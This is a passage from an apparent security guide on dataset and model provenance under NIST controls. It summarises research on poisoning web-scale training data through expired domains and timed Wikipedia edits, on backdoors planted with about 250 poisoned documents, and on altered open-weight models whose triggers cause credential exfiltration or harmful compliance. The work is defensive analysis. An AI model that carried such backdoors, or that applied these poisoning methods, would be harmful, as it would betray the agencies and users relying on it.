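The provenance record for the dam classifier identifies its training data by a single digest, *D*. To recompute *D*, an auditor needs the same bytes in the same arrangement, and a dataset can be arranged in many more ways than a model release. Some of the data may also be hosted on web servers and change before the audit.

### What to fix before computing a digest

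Suppose the vendor trained the classifier on a million photographs. Two engineers can hold the same photographs and still compute different digests, for several reasons:

- One of them packed the photographs into 500 shards and the other into 1,000.
- They stored the records in a different order. Order can also affect training, because a shuffle with a fixed random seed gives a different sequence if it starts from a different one.
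- They encoded the same content differently. One may have saved the label table as CSV and the other as Parquet, two common file formats. In text data, Unicode can represent "é" as one character or two.
- They used different versions of the labels, or divided the photographs differently into training and test sets.

The simplest solution is to designate one copy as the snapshot and hash its files exactly as they are. Anyone who needs another format converts the snapshot with a recorded version of the conversion program, and the converted files get their own digests. Sentry, the GPU method described earlier, avoids the order problem by adding the item digests, but the sum cannot detect reordering.

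The snapshot should include the file that assigns records to training and test sets. *MagBridge-Battery* (2026), a synthetic dataset about lithium-ion batteries, provides a SHA-256 checksum for every file and includes two such splits. In the recommended split, no battery cell appears in more than one subset. In the other, 59 cells do, and the dataset includes it only to show how much the overlap inflates a model's score. If a vendor records the digest of the split file as well as the data, a buyer can tell which split produced a test result.

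A dataset manifest, like the one in an OMS signature, lists a name and a digest for each file. A million image files would need a million entries, and the manifest would exceed 100 megabytes. Packing the images into shards of 1,000 reduces the manifest to 1,000 entries, but a mismatch then shows only that something in a shard has changed.

### Checking one record in a million

A Merkle tree, which Sentry uses for weights, also lets someone check a single dataset record against one short signed digest. For four records with digests *d*₁ to *d*₄, the publisher computes *P* = *H*(*d*₁ ‖ *d*₂) and *Q* = *H*(*d*₃ ‖ *d*₄), then signs the root, *R* = *H*(*P* ‖ *Q*).

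To prove that the third record belongs to the dataset, the publisher supplies the record, *d*₄ and *P*. Without seeing the other three records, the checker hashes the third record to get *d*₃, computes *Q* from *d*₃ and *d*₄, computes the root from *P* and *Q*, and compares it with the signed *R*.

Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of records it can hold but adds only one digest to a proof. Twenty levels hold 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 records, so a proof for one photograph in a million needs 20 digests of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes, whereas a full list of digests takes 32 megabytes. An attacker would need a second preimage somewhere along the path to pass off an altered photograph. Careful designs also add one marker byte before hashing a record and a different one before hashing a pair of digests. Without the markers, someone could present the 64 bytes *d*₁ ‖ *d*₂ as a record.

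If the vendor uses the root as *D* and sorts the digests before building the tree, it can also prove that a photograph was absent by showing two neighboring digests between which the missing one would have to lie. The proof rules out only exact copies, because a photograph that has been resized or saved again has a different digest.

### Names that move

A download instruction usually refers to a dataset by name, and the same name can refer to different data over time. The common kinds of reference differ in what they fix:

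| Reference | What it fixes | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| `main` or "latest" | Nothing | Everything, whenever the publisher updates it |
| A version tag such as `v2.1` | Nothing enforceable | Everything, if the publisher moves the tag |
| A Git commit ID | Every file in the repository at that commit | Files that a script in the repository downloads from elsewhere |
| The digest of a manifest | Every file in the manifest | Files outside the manifest |

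Hugging Face's dataset library loads the `main` branch unless the user specifies another revision. A training script that names only the dataset can therefore read different data in June and July, even if the script hasn't changed. The security plan should record the full commit ID and a SHA-256 manifest digest.

The discussion of SR-4 advises organizations to maintain "provenance baselines" for systems and related data, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SR-04*, an online copy of the text. A pinned digest makes a good baseline because nobody can quietly redefine the value that later changes are measured against. An agency that relies on a dataset also needs its own copy, because the digest does not keep the data available if the publisher deletes the repository.

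### Takedowns and privacy deletions

The owner of a pinned copy sometimes has to change it. For example, a hiker whose face appears in a photograph in the dam set might ask the agency to delete the photograph. SI-18(4) requires organizations to correct or delete personal information when the individual asks, and the base control, SI-18, requires them to correct or delete personal information that is inaccurate or outdated. FedRAMP assigns neither to any of its classes, but NIST's separate privacy baseline for systems that handle personal information includes both.

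Deleting one photograph changes the digest of its shard and invalidates the signature on the snapshot. Under SI-7, the deletion is an authorized change if the agency approves it as it would a retrained model and signs the result as a new snapshot. The change record should link the old and new digests and give the reason for the deletion. The agency also has to find every other copy, including backups and disks carried to isolated networks, which is much easier with a custody log.

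The provenance statement for the deployed classifier still refers to the old digest, but after the deletion nobody can recompute that digest from the files. If the agency used a Merkle tree and keeps the deleted photograph's digest as a placeholder, the other 999,999 photographs can still be checked against the original root. *HackerSignal* (2026), a dataset for research on cyber threats, does something similar on a larger scale. For some sources, it publishes the identifiers, timestamps, lengths and hashes of the texts but withholds the texts themselves.

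A digest of short personal data can reveal the data, although a digest of a photograph reveals practically nothing about it. There are only a billion possible nine-digit Social Security numbers, and a computer can hash all of them in seconds to find the match. For records this short, the publisher should combine each one with a long random value before hashing, and destroy that value when deleting the record.

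None of this changes a model that has already learned from the deleted photograph. The agency has to decide separately whether to retrain it.

### Datasets published as lists of addresses

The image dataset LAION-5B consists only of captions and web addresses. Its roughly five billion entries point to several hundred terabytes of images. Publishers release lists like this instead of the images because of storage costs, copyright and privacy.

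The images at the addresses in such a list can change, even though the captions stay fixed. In split-view poisoning, an attacker changes what an address returns after the curators saw it and before others download it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an attacker can often do this legally and cheaply by buying expired domain names. The attacker does not need to know when anyone will download the dataset, because every download after the purchase gets the new images.

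To measure the exposure, they looked up every domain in ten datasets from two data centers, in May and again in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record of it, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. They then worked out how many images an attacker could control for $1,000, buying the domains with the most images per dollar first. The table gives results for seven of the datasets:

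| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Controllable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
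| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | at least 3 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | at least 7 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | at least 15 |

Even 0.05 percent of LAION-400M is about 200,000 images. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed. On COYO-700M's release day, 0.1 percent of its images were already on domains that an attacker could buy for under $1,000, because its publishers had taken nearly a year to collect it.

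To measure downloads, Carlini and colleagues ran a separate experiment in which they bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged requests for the images. They counted an IP address as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90 percent of that dataset's images on those domains and those images made up at least half of its requests there. Over six months they saw more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. Their server returned a "not found" error each time, so they poisoned none of them.

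They also tested whether the attack works when the captions stay fixed. On their own copy of LAION-400M, they chose captions that suited the attack, replaced the matching images (1,000 for each target), and trained an image model on the result. In separate tests, the attack made the model assign a chosen picture to a wrong category for 60 percent of the targets and made a safety filter flag a harmless picture as sexual content for 90 percent.

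Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already carried out this attack and found none. In CC3M, only one domain matched the pattern, and it belonged to a speculator who served advertisements. They could inspect only a sample of the changed domains in LAION-400M, so the search is good evidence against crude, large-scale attacks but weaker evidence against a careful one.

#### What the maintainers did

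Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers of all ten datasets. The maintainers of six (CC3M, Conceptual 12M and four from LAION) have since released SHA-256 hashes of their images. Carlini and colleagues also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the tool behind about three-quarters of the requests they logged.

Hashes help only if the downloading tool checks them. FaceScrub and PubFig already included hashes when the study began, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could check them, and for PubFig the user had to run the check separately. The paper lists three large datasets published after its first release (MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC), and none of them included hashes.

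### What to sign

A publisher or user of such a dataset can sign three different things, and people may describe any of them as "the signed dataset":

- The *address list* contains the web addresses and captions.
- The *hashed list* adds a digest of each image, computed from the bytes the curator saw.
- The *downloaded copy* is the set of image files that one user received.

The table assumes that a trustworthy party makes each signature and that the user checks it.

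| Event | Address list | Hashed list | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits a caption in the list before the download | Detects it | Detects it | Misses it |
| A web server returns a different image | Misses it | Detects it | Misses it |
| A website resizes an image for harmless reasons | Accepts the image | Rejects the image | Accepts the image |
| Someone alters an image on the user's disk after the download | Misses it | Detects it, if the user checks again | Detects it |
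| An attacker changed the image before the curator saw it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

Suppose the dam vendor builds its training set from a public list. In March the curator records a photograph at olddams.example with the caption "sound concrete". The domain expires in June, and an attacker buys it in July. The attacker cannot edit the caption, so they serve a photograph of cracked concrete next to a yellow survey mark. The vendor downloads, hashes and signs the set in September.

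The signature on the address list is still valid because the image's address and caption have not changed. A list that included image hashes would have exposed the swap, because the new image's digest differs from the one the curator computed in March. The vendor's signature on its downloaded copy covers the attacker's photograph, so every later integrity check confirms that the photograph is exactly as the vendor received it. If an engineer replaces it with the original, the SI-7 check will report the repair as an unauthorized change until someone approves it.

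The hashed list and the downloaded copy work best together. The vendor should check each image against the hashed list at download, discard those that do not match, and sign the rest. The provenance record can list the digest of the hashed list as an input, along with the number of images that failed the check.

A hashed list can give weaker protection if its hashes cover the wrong data or were computed too late. LAION published a version of its five-billion-entry dataset with a hash in each row, but Carlini and colleagues point out that the hash covered the text of the address and caption, not the image, so it gave no more protection against a swapped image than a signed address list. If a maintainer adds hashes years later by downloading the images again, the hashes will match whatever the servers return that day, including any image that an attacker has already replaced.

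### The price of strict hashes

Carlini and colleagues had a copy of CC3M from 2018 and downloaded the same addresses again in 2023:

| CC3M images | Number |
|---|---|
| In the original dataset | 3.3 million |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million |
| Still online with a matching hash | 1.1 million |

A user who enforced the hashes would therefore have rejected 1.8 million of the 2.9 million images still online, or about 62 percent, and kept a third of the original dataset. Websites often re-encode, crop and resize images, and each of these operations changes the digest. Carlini and colleagues compared LAION-400M with a copy they downloaded five months after its release and found that about 175 million of its roughly 400 million images had changed noticeably. They found no malicious changes in the few thousand domains they sampled.

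A *perceptual hash* is designed to stay the same when an image changes only slightly, so it would keep most of these images. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes. They can detect ordinary replacements, but they don't protect against deliberate poisoning, because an attacker can craft a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original.

This loss of data explains some of the reluctance to use hashes. LAION made its hashes optional, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to users preferring accurate models to secure ones. The paper's peer reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, so it reveals no flaw in established security methods. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked this protection. Both points seem right. Hash checks are decades old, but they exclude enough data that most users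 will not adopt them unless required to.

An agency is in a better position than most users because it rarely needs hundreds of millions of images. It can enforce the hashes and accept the loss of images that no longer match, or review each changed image as new data before using it. If the law and the license allow it, the agency can also get a complete copy from the curator and no longer depend on the original websites.

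### Edits made just before a snapshot

Some publishers distribute the data itself in scheduled snapshots. Wikipedia is the best-known example, and most language models are trained on its snapshots. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but volunteers remove most vandalism quickly. In *frontrunning poisoning*, an attacker makes a malicious edit just before the snapshot process copies the page. Even if volunteers revert the edit within the hour, it remains in that snapshot permanently.

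If a bad edit is already in the file when the publisher computes the digest, every user's download will match the digest and a signature on the snapshot will be valid. A hashed list would not help either, because its hashes would come from the copy with the bad edit.

The attacker has to know when the process will reach a particular page. In 2022, English Wikipedia started its snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked through the articles in a fixed order, and the whole process took nearly a day. The speed hardly changed from one snapshot to the next, so Carlini and colleagues could predict the time for article *i* from the previous run:

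*t*ᵢ ≈ *t*₀ + (*t*ᵢ,prev − *t*₀,prev)

Here *t*₀ is the start time of the current snapshot, and the terms marked "prev" come from the previous one. If the process reached an article 5 hours and 20 minutes after the previous snapshot started, and the new snapshot starts at midnight, it will reach the article at about 5:20. The predictions were usually correct to within about 30 minutes.

A malicious Wikipedia edit fails if it comes too late for the snapshot, or so early that someone reverts it first. Carlini and colleagues studied 18 months of edits and found that about 32 percent of reversions took more than an hour. They combined this with the errors in predicting snapshot times and calculated that an attacker who edited at the best moment could have placed a malicious edit in 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia's articles. For 35 other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 percent,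 with a median of 8.2 percent.

The researchers made no edits, so these figures are estimates. The estimates use cautious assumptions about timing but ignore Wikipedia's limits on how fast one user can edit and its bans on abusive accounts. An attacker is unlikely to poison 6.5 percent of the encyclopedia, but one targeting a few hundred articles would meet far fewer obstacles and could try again at the next snapshot.

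Carlini and colleagues proposed two defenses to Wikipedia:

- Copy the articles in random order over 24 hours. Vandalism took 2.5 hours on average to detect, so this would protect about 90 percent of articles from an edit at a random time.
- Hold the snapshot for a day before release and apply corrections from trusted editors. Extending the review period from five minutes to a day would raise the share of reverted vandalism from 50 to 90 percent.

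An agency can get some of the same benefit without Wikipedia's help by comparing two consecutive snapshots and using only the passages that appear in both. This excludes edits that volunteers reverted between the snapshots, but the text is a few weeks older.

These defenses all depend on someone objecting to an edit. *Small edits, large models* (2026) studies how edits by the group Pro-Animal Wikipedians influenced language models. The edits were factual, followed Wikipedia's policies and survived normal review. They were not poisoning in any ordinary sense, but a manipulator who wrote as carefully would also get past a one-day delay.

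### Measurements since 2023

Later research has moved from lists of images to the web text used to train language models. According to *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris et al., 2026), the main open text datasets, including C4, RefinedWeb, Dolma and FineWeb, derive from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Their makers treat the archive as ground truth and compete on how they filter it. A digest of one of these datasets therefore covers a downloaded copy in the sense above. It pins what the crawler received, and there is no earlier reviewed version to compare it with.

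*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines content that outsiders can add to other people's pages, such as public comments. This route does not require an attacker to buy a domain or track a snapshot schedule. The paper estimates a 0.15 percent probability of inclusion across Common Crawl. Wikipedia makes up 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent training set, so an attacker who reached 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's articles would reach only about 0.004 percent of Dolma 3. The comparison is rough because the 0.15 and 0.004 percent figures measure different things, but it suggests that comments are the larger vulnerability. Even tiny shares can matter, because an attacker needs surprisingly few documents.

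Carlini and colleagues had found no sign of real attacks through expired domains, but some people now poison web data openly. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines publicly available tools for doing this, including Poison Fountain, a web service that generates pages of text and code. The study runs the service's output through the kinds of filter that dataset builders use, such as checks for duplicates, language and predictability, and compares it with ordinary web data. A Poison Fountain page is poisoned from the start, so the attack doesn't depend on swapping an image or timing an edit. A hash taken at curation would only show whether the page had changed since then.

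### The May 2025 guidance and the controls

On 22 May 2025 the National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025). Its figures for both attacks come from Carlini and colleagues. The guidance is advisory, and CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) says that defense contractors, owners of national security systems and federal agencies are "encouraged" to review it.

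For lists like LAION's, NSA recommends that curators attach a hash to every item, and that users check it at download and discard any item that fails. It also recommends that curators periodically download the data again and remove or flag anything that has changed. For Wikipedia-style snapshots, NSA recommends randomizing the order in which content is captured or freezing edits during review. It advises users to take only snapshots that a trusted party has verified.

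NSA refers readers to SP 800-53 for general practice but does not match its own recommendations to individual controls. The table gives one way to match them. A dataset is information under any reading of the catalog, so SI-7(6) applies to it but SI-7(15) and CM-14 do not. Those two controls can still apply to a loading script in the same repository.

| Practice | SI-7 | SR-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Check each item's hash at download and discard failures | SI-7(1), with "at download" as an event | SR-4(3) |
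| Sign the dataset when it arrives | SI-7(6) | First entry in the custody record |
| Check hashes during storage and transport | SI-7(1) | SR-4(2), at each handover |
| Check the database's certificate before a training run; if it fails, stop and audit | SI-7(1), SI-7(7) | None |
| Have the person who changes the data sign the new version | SI-7(6) | SR-4 and SR-4(1) |
| Keep an append-only, signed record of data changes | SI-7, if the owner lists the record | SR-4 |
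| Obtain a certificate that the data contains no known compromised material | None | Some evidence for SR-4(4) |
| Randomize or delay snapshots | None | None |

The order of the first two rows matters. NSA tells users to verify a dataset as far as they can before ingestion and to sign it at ingestion. An agency that only signs the dataset can detect later changes to its downloaded copy, but that copy contains whatever the web servers returned.

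Signing each revision is particularly useful for SR-4. Under the control's discussion, organizations should ensure "non-repudiation" of change records, meaning that the person who made a change cannot plausibly deny it. A shared account would not achieve this. NSA also recommends quantum-resistant signatures for training data. OMS does not yet offer them, so an agency that follows the advice closely needs another tool to sign its datasets.

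NSA asks curators to certify, to the best of their ability, that their data is clean, so a curator who never noticed a poisoned image can honestly certify a dataset that contains it. SR-4(4) requires the organization to validate a product's composition, so the certificate can support that validation but cannot replace it.

Randomized and delayed snapshots don't fall under either control because they affect the data before anyone computes a digest. An agency that wants them can require them in its contract with the data supplier and list that contract term under SR-3 or SR-5. SR-5 covers procurement methods for reducing supply chain risk, and FedRAMP includes it in Classes B, C and D.

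NSA can offer less protection for data crawled from the open web. It acknowledges that this data has no trusted curator to spot malicious edits and no original version to hash. It suggests relying on agreement between sources, for example by accepting a caption for an image only if the pair appears on many websites. This makes an attack harder, but it also discards anything that appears only once, which could be most of the data for a narrow subject such as cracks in dams. NSA advises organizations that lack the resources to examine web-crawled data not to use it until some kind of trust infrastructure exists.

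## Poisoning that happened before signing

An agency that takes NSA's advice and avoids web-crawled data in its own training still inherits such data when it deploys an openly released language model, because the publisher has already trained on it. What the agency receives is a directory of files, perhaps with a valid signature. It is tempting to reason from the signature to the model's safety:

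1. The signature verifies.
2. The publisher named in the contract made the signature.
3. That publisher signs only models it built.
4. Everything that went into the build was sound.

Therefore the model is safe to use.

| Claim | What can support it | How it can be false |
|---|---|---|
| The signature verifies | A full OMS check of every file, under SI-7(6), SI-7(15) or SR-4(3) | A faulty script reports success after a failed check |
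| The publisher made it | A key or identity that the agency obtained separately, under SR-4(3) or CM-14 | Someone has stolen the key or hijacked the account |
| The publisher signs only what it built | The publisher's release procedure and its signed build provenance, under SR-4 and SR-4(1) | The publisher signs a model it received from elsewhere, or its build record is false |
| The inputs were sound | Inspection of the data, code and parent models, which SR-4(4) can require | An attacker poisoned the training data or a parent model |

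Hashes and signatures provide much of the evidence for the first two claims, some for the claim about the builder, and none for the claim about the inputs. Evidence about the inputs has to come from people or programs that examined them, and a signature can only record who reported the result.

The claim about the builder is also hard to meet, because few publishers build a model entirely by themselves. Chang and colleagues list what a modern model can inherit from other organizations: base weights, synthetic training data, tokenizers, reward signals, and "teacher" models whose answers it learned to imitate. If the dam vendor started from a general image model and trained it further on photographs of concrete, the vendor's signature covers the result of both. A backdoor in the general model could remain in the signed one. Cisco reports that earlier research has shown such traits can survive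 further training and re-release under a new name.

Even if all four claims are true, the model may not be safe to use, because safety depends on how the model is used, which the signer may not know. For example, a classifier built honestly from clean photographs of dry concrete may miss cracks in wet concrete.

### Why hashing gives no help with the inputs

Integrity checks compare data with a reference. If an attacker changes a finished model, its digest no longer matches that of the original. But if the attacker poisons the training data, training produces only the poisoned weights *w′*. The publisher then computes *s* = Sign(*sk*, *H*(*w′*)), and every later check of *w′* returns "accept". Nobody can compute the digest of the clean weights for comparison, because nobody trained them.

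If a model is poisoned before it is signed, the signature protects it just as it would a clean one. Even if someone removed the backdoor, the repaired model would fail the vendor's signature check.

Signing earlier in the process does not solve this. Signing each checkpoint during training exposes tampering between checkpoints, but poisoned documents change the model through training itself. Signing the dataset at ingestion does not help either, because the documents are already in it. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) treats the soundness of inputs as separate work. Its *Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026) lists protecting data during collection, processing and training, and securing the training environment, alongside provenance tracking.

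### How little poisoned data is enough

Large training sets long seemed to offer some protection against poisoning, because earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data. For a large model, even 0.1 percent is an enormous amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption.

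The researchers trained language models of four sizes from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The documents taught a simple backdoor, in which the model produces gibberish after a trigger phrase and otherwise writes normally. The researchers also varied the amount of clean text for the two smallest sizes and repeated every setting three times, for 72 models in total.

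The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The table shows the 250 documents' share of the training text, based on the paper's average of 1,680 tokens (word pieces) per document.

| Weights in the model | Training text, in tokens | Share from 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% |
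| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The attack worked about equally well even though the poisoned share of the training data fell by a factor of more than 20. Souly and colleagues measured success by how much the trigger raised perplexity. They counted a rise above 50 as noticeable damage to the text, and the poisoned models' perplexity rose by more than 200.

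The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and the number of poisoned examples determined whether the attack succeeded, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on standard tests. This matters for agencies because an integrator may fine-tune a model on data from outside contractors and then sign the result in good faith.

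These experiments are strong evidence that a large training set does not dilute poison in the way people had assumed. They are weaker evidence that an outsider could plant a harmful backdoor in a commercial model, for several reasons:

- The researchers put the documents straight into the training data. A real attacker's pages would first have to get through a publisher's filters, so 250 is the number that must arrive, not the number to plant.
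- The backdoors trained into models from the start were simple ones. More complicated behavior may need more documents.
- The largest model had 13 billion weights, which is small by current standards.
- Publishers train a model further before releasing it, and the study did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic versions of that training. In a related test, in which the trigger made a model switch from English to German, continued training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

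All of this poisoning happens before an honest publisher would sign anything, except for changes made to data between curation and download, which a hashed list can expose.

### Two models that someone changed after release

Two demonstrations from autumn 2026 altered finished models, which is the kind of change a publisher's signature does expose.

ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* (6 October 2026) reports that the security company built a backdoored copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and ran it inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding assistant. When a request contained a trigger phrase, the model used the assistant's tools to send the project's stored credentials to an outside server. The backdoor activated in all 50 tests with the trigger, and the model chose the correct action in all 50 tests without it. The exercise cost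 less than $50.

Fifty successes out of 50 still allow a true failure rate of up to about 6 percent. The low cost matters more, because almost anyone could afford the attack. The model contains only the address of the attacker's instructions, so the attacker can change what the backdoor does months later. The weights would stay the same, so a daily digest check would still pass.

The "abliterated" models in the title are copies edited to no longer refuse requests. People download them for that change, so they would not be surprised if a copy failed a check against the original publisher's signature.

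The other demonstration, *BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), concerns a newer type of language model with a built-in memory, a large table of learned values that the model looks up and mixes into its calculations. The researchers, from Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe, altered 32.8 million of the 176 billion weights in Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, or 0.019 percent, all in the part that connects the memory to the rest of the network. At 16 bits per weight, that is about 66 megabytes in a model of 352 gigabytes.

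The altered model was meant to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The researchers tested this on two public sets of such requests, using a separately altered copy of the model for each. The table gives the share of requests for which the model produced harmful content.

| Model | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
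| Original, with trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Altered, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Altered, with trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

Without the trigger, the altered model looked slightly safer than the original on HarmBench, by one request out of 115. An agency comparing the two scores would have no reason to suspect the altered copy. On 100 ordinary factual questions, the altered model got 84 percent right and the original 87 percent.

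Fogel and colleagues also built a tool that checks the files against a manifest signed by the publisher. It accepted the original model and rejected the altered one. The 66 megabytes of changes were as easy to detect as a complete replacement would have been, provided the check covered them. A tool that verified only the memory table would have missed the attack, because the researchers left the table unchanged. They note that their tool cannot detect a model that was already malicious when its publisher made it or validly signed it.

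These cases differ in when the poisoning happened, and therefore in what a signature can do. The next table assumes that the original publisher signed its release and that anyone who redistributes a copy signs that copy.

| Case | When the change happened | Original publisher's signature | Redistributor's signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 poisoned documents (Souly and colleagues) | During training, before signing | Accepts the model | Accepts the model |
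| Backdoored Qwen2.5 copy (ProjectDiscovery) | After release | Rejects the copy | Accepts the copy |
| Altered memory in Qwen3.8 (BadEngram) | After release | Rejects the copy | Accepts the copy |

An insider at the original publisher could make the same changes to the weights after training but before signing, and the model would also pass verification against that publisher's signature.

A model can behave in unwanted ways even if nobody has tampered with it after release. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code When Told It's for US*, reported in October that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote code that was 19 percent more likely to be hackable when the task was for a US defense contractor. This difference doesn't by itself show intent, since a model can pick up associations from ordinary text. For a defense program, the cause may matter less than the effect, which would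 be the same in a genuine copy of the model.

### Looking for hidden behavior

Evidence about the training inputs, or their effect on the model, has to come from outside the signature. Publishers can filter their data before training, and researchers are developing ways to find backdoors afterwards. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes several properties that backdoored models tend to have, as groundwork for a practical scanner. A scan that finds nothing is useful but does not prove that a model is clean, because an attacker may have used a trigger or technique that the scanner does not cover.

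### What signing does contribute

Signing is still worthwhile, mainly because behavioral testing cannot replace it. On 16 October, *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced a joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA. The paper advises organizations to "establish provenance before behavior" by using signatures to confirm that they have the file the publisher released. Its reason, as quoted in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, is that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves".

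A test result applies only to the tested files. A publisher's signature lets users of a release share test results, because a flaw that one customer finds in version 3 is then known to be in every verified copy of version 3. The same holds for published scores. On 1 December 2026 NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for measuring and reducing model risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis now uses the risk categories from the Microsoft and NVIDIA work in a public safety index. An agency can rely on a score in such an index only if it knows that it holds the release that was scored.

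Signing also helps after something goes wrong.

Suppose inspectors discover that the deployed classifier ignores cracks next to yellow survey marks. If the files on the server still match the vendor's signed manifest, the behavior was there when the vendor signed. Investigators can then concentrate on the vendor's staff, the labeling contractor, the photographs, any parent model, and anyone else who could have signed as the vendor. They can set aside the download site, the company mirror, the courier and the agency's own administrators. If the files do not match, investigators would start with the second group. Without a signature, they could not set aside either group.

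Signatures are less useful for investigating poisoned web data. Investigators could use a valid signature to establish that the 250 documents were in the training set before signing. But the signature would identify only the signer, who is one of the victims, and anyone able to publish a web page could have written the documents.

In October 2026 somebody planted a backdoor in a build of the Claude Code extension, which adds Anthropic's coding assistant to code editors. Cursor, which makes one of the affected editors, said that the bad version was in its marketplace for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users, whom it planned to contact directly, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026). Cursor could set those limits because it knew the exact version and when the marketplace had offered it, which is the information a recall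 needs.

Model weights often lack that kind of central record, since anyone can copy them from a hub and pass them on. A digest can take its place. If a curator announces that a particular dataset snapshot contained poisoned documents, an agency with good records can work forward from it:

1. Search the provenance statements for the snapshot's digest, which gives the root digests of the models trained on it.
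2. Search servers, storage buckets and backups for files that match those models' manifests.
3. Follow the conversion records to quantized and fine-tuned copies, whose digests are different.
4. Add all of these digests to the blocklist and keep one copy of each model as evidence.

An agency can search its provenance statements for the snapshot's digest, and the signatures make those statements dependable. If the vendor also signs its withdrawal notice with its usual identity, an attacker cannot shut down a working system by sending a false one. An agency without provenance statements has to ask every vendor whether it used the snapshot, and may not get an answer.

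Signing preserves evidence of poisoning, because a publisher that has signed a model cannot later swap in a clean version and claim that it was the original. If the publisher signed versions 1, 2 and 3, investigators can test each for the yellow-mark behavior and find out when it first appeared, so they know which training run and data to examine.

### "Verified" as a safety mark

Signing might do harm if a program office sees a "verified" badge, concludes that the model is safe, and skips its own tests.

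NVIDIA correctly states that its signatures let customers verify a model's origin and integrity, but it also describes signing as a step from "implicit to explicit trust". An engineer will probably read "trust" as confidence about where the files came from, while a manager comparing two products may read it as confidence in the model. The padlock icon in web browsers caused similar confusion. It meant that the connection was encrypted, but many people thought it meant that the website was honest. Google removed the icon from Chrome's address bar in 2023, partly for that reason.

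It is unclear how often people misread a model badge this way. The risk is probably highest where the decision-maker is far from the person who ran the check. It also grows if signed models remain rare, because a badge that few models have looks like an award.

The misreading is a reason to change the label rather than to stop signing. An agency that stopped checking signatures would lose its protection against altered copies such as the two Qwen models and would be no better at finding poisoned training data. A badge that reads "Signed by the vendor on 3 March; files unchanged" is much harder to misread than "Verified". A security plan can avoid the same confusion by listing integrity, identity, training data and test results separately.

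The Microsoft and NVIDIA paper advises organizations to record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk. Few publishers sign, so most open models would get this entry. The same reasoning applies to signed models. Researchers at the security company F5, quoted in the same Help Net Security article, say of Chinese open-weight models that in most cases the developers do not disclose the training data and nothing guarantees the integrity of the training process. Many Western releases also come without their training data. If an agency cannot examine what went into a model, it should record the soundness of the inputs as an open risk, whether or not the signature is valid.

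Recording the risk also gives the agency a reason to limit it. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend layered safeguards that an organization can update faster than the model, including filters on inputs and outputs, access restrictions and human oversight. An agency can apply these without knowing whether the model is clean. In ProjectDiscovery's demonstration, the backdoor could steal credentials only because the assistant could read them and reach an outside server. Keeping credentials out of the assistant's reach (AC-6, Least Privilege) and blocking unapproved connections (SC-7, Boundary Protection) would stop that theft even if the backdoored model were installed with a valid signature.

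## How assessors test these controls for an authority to operate

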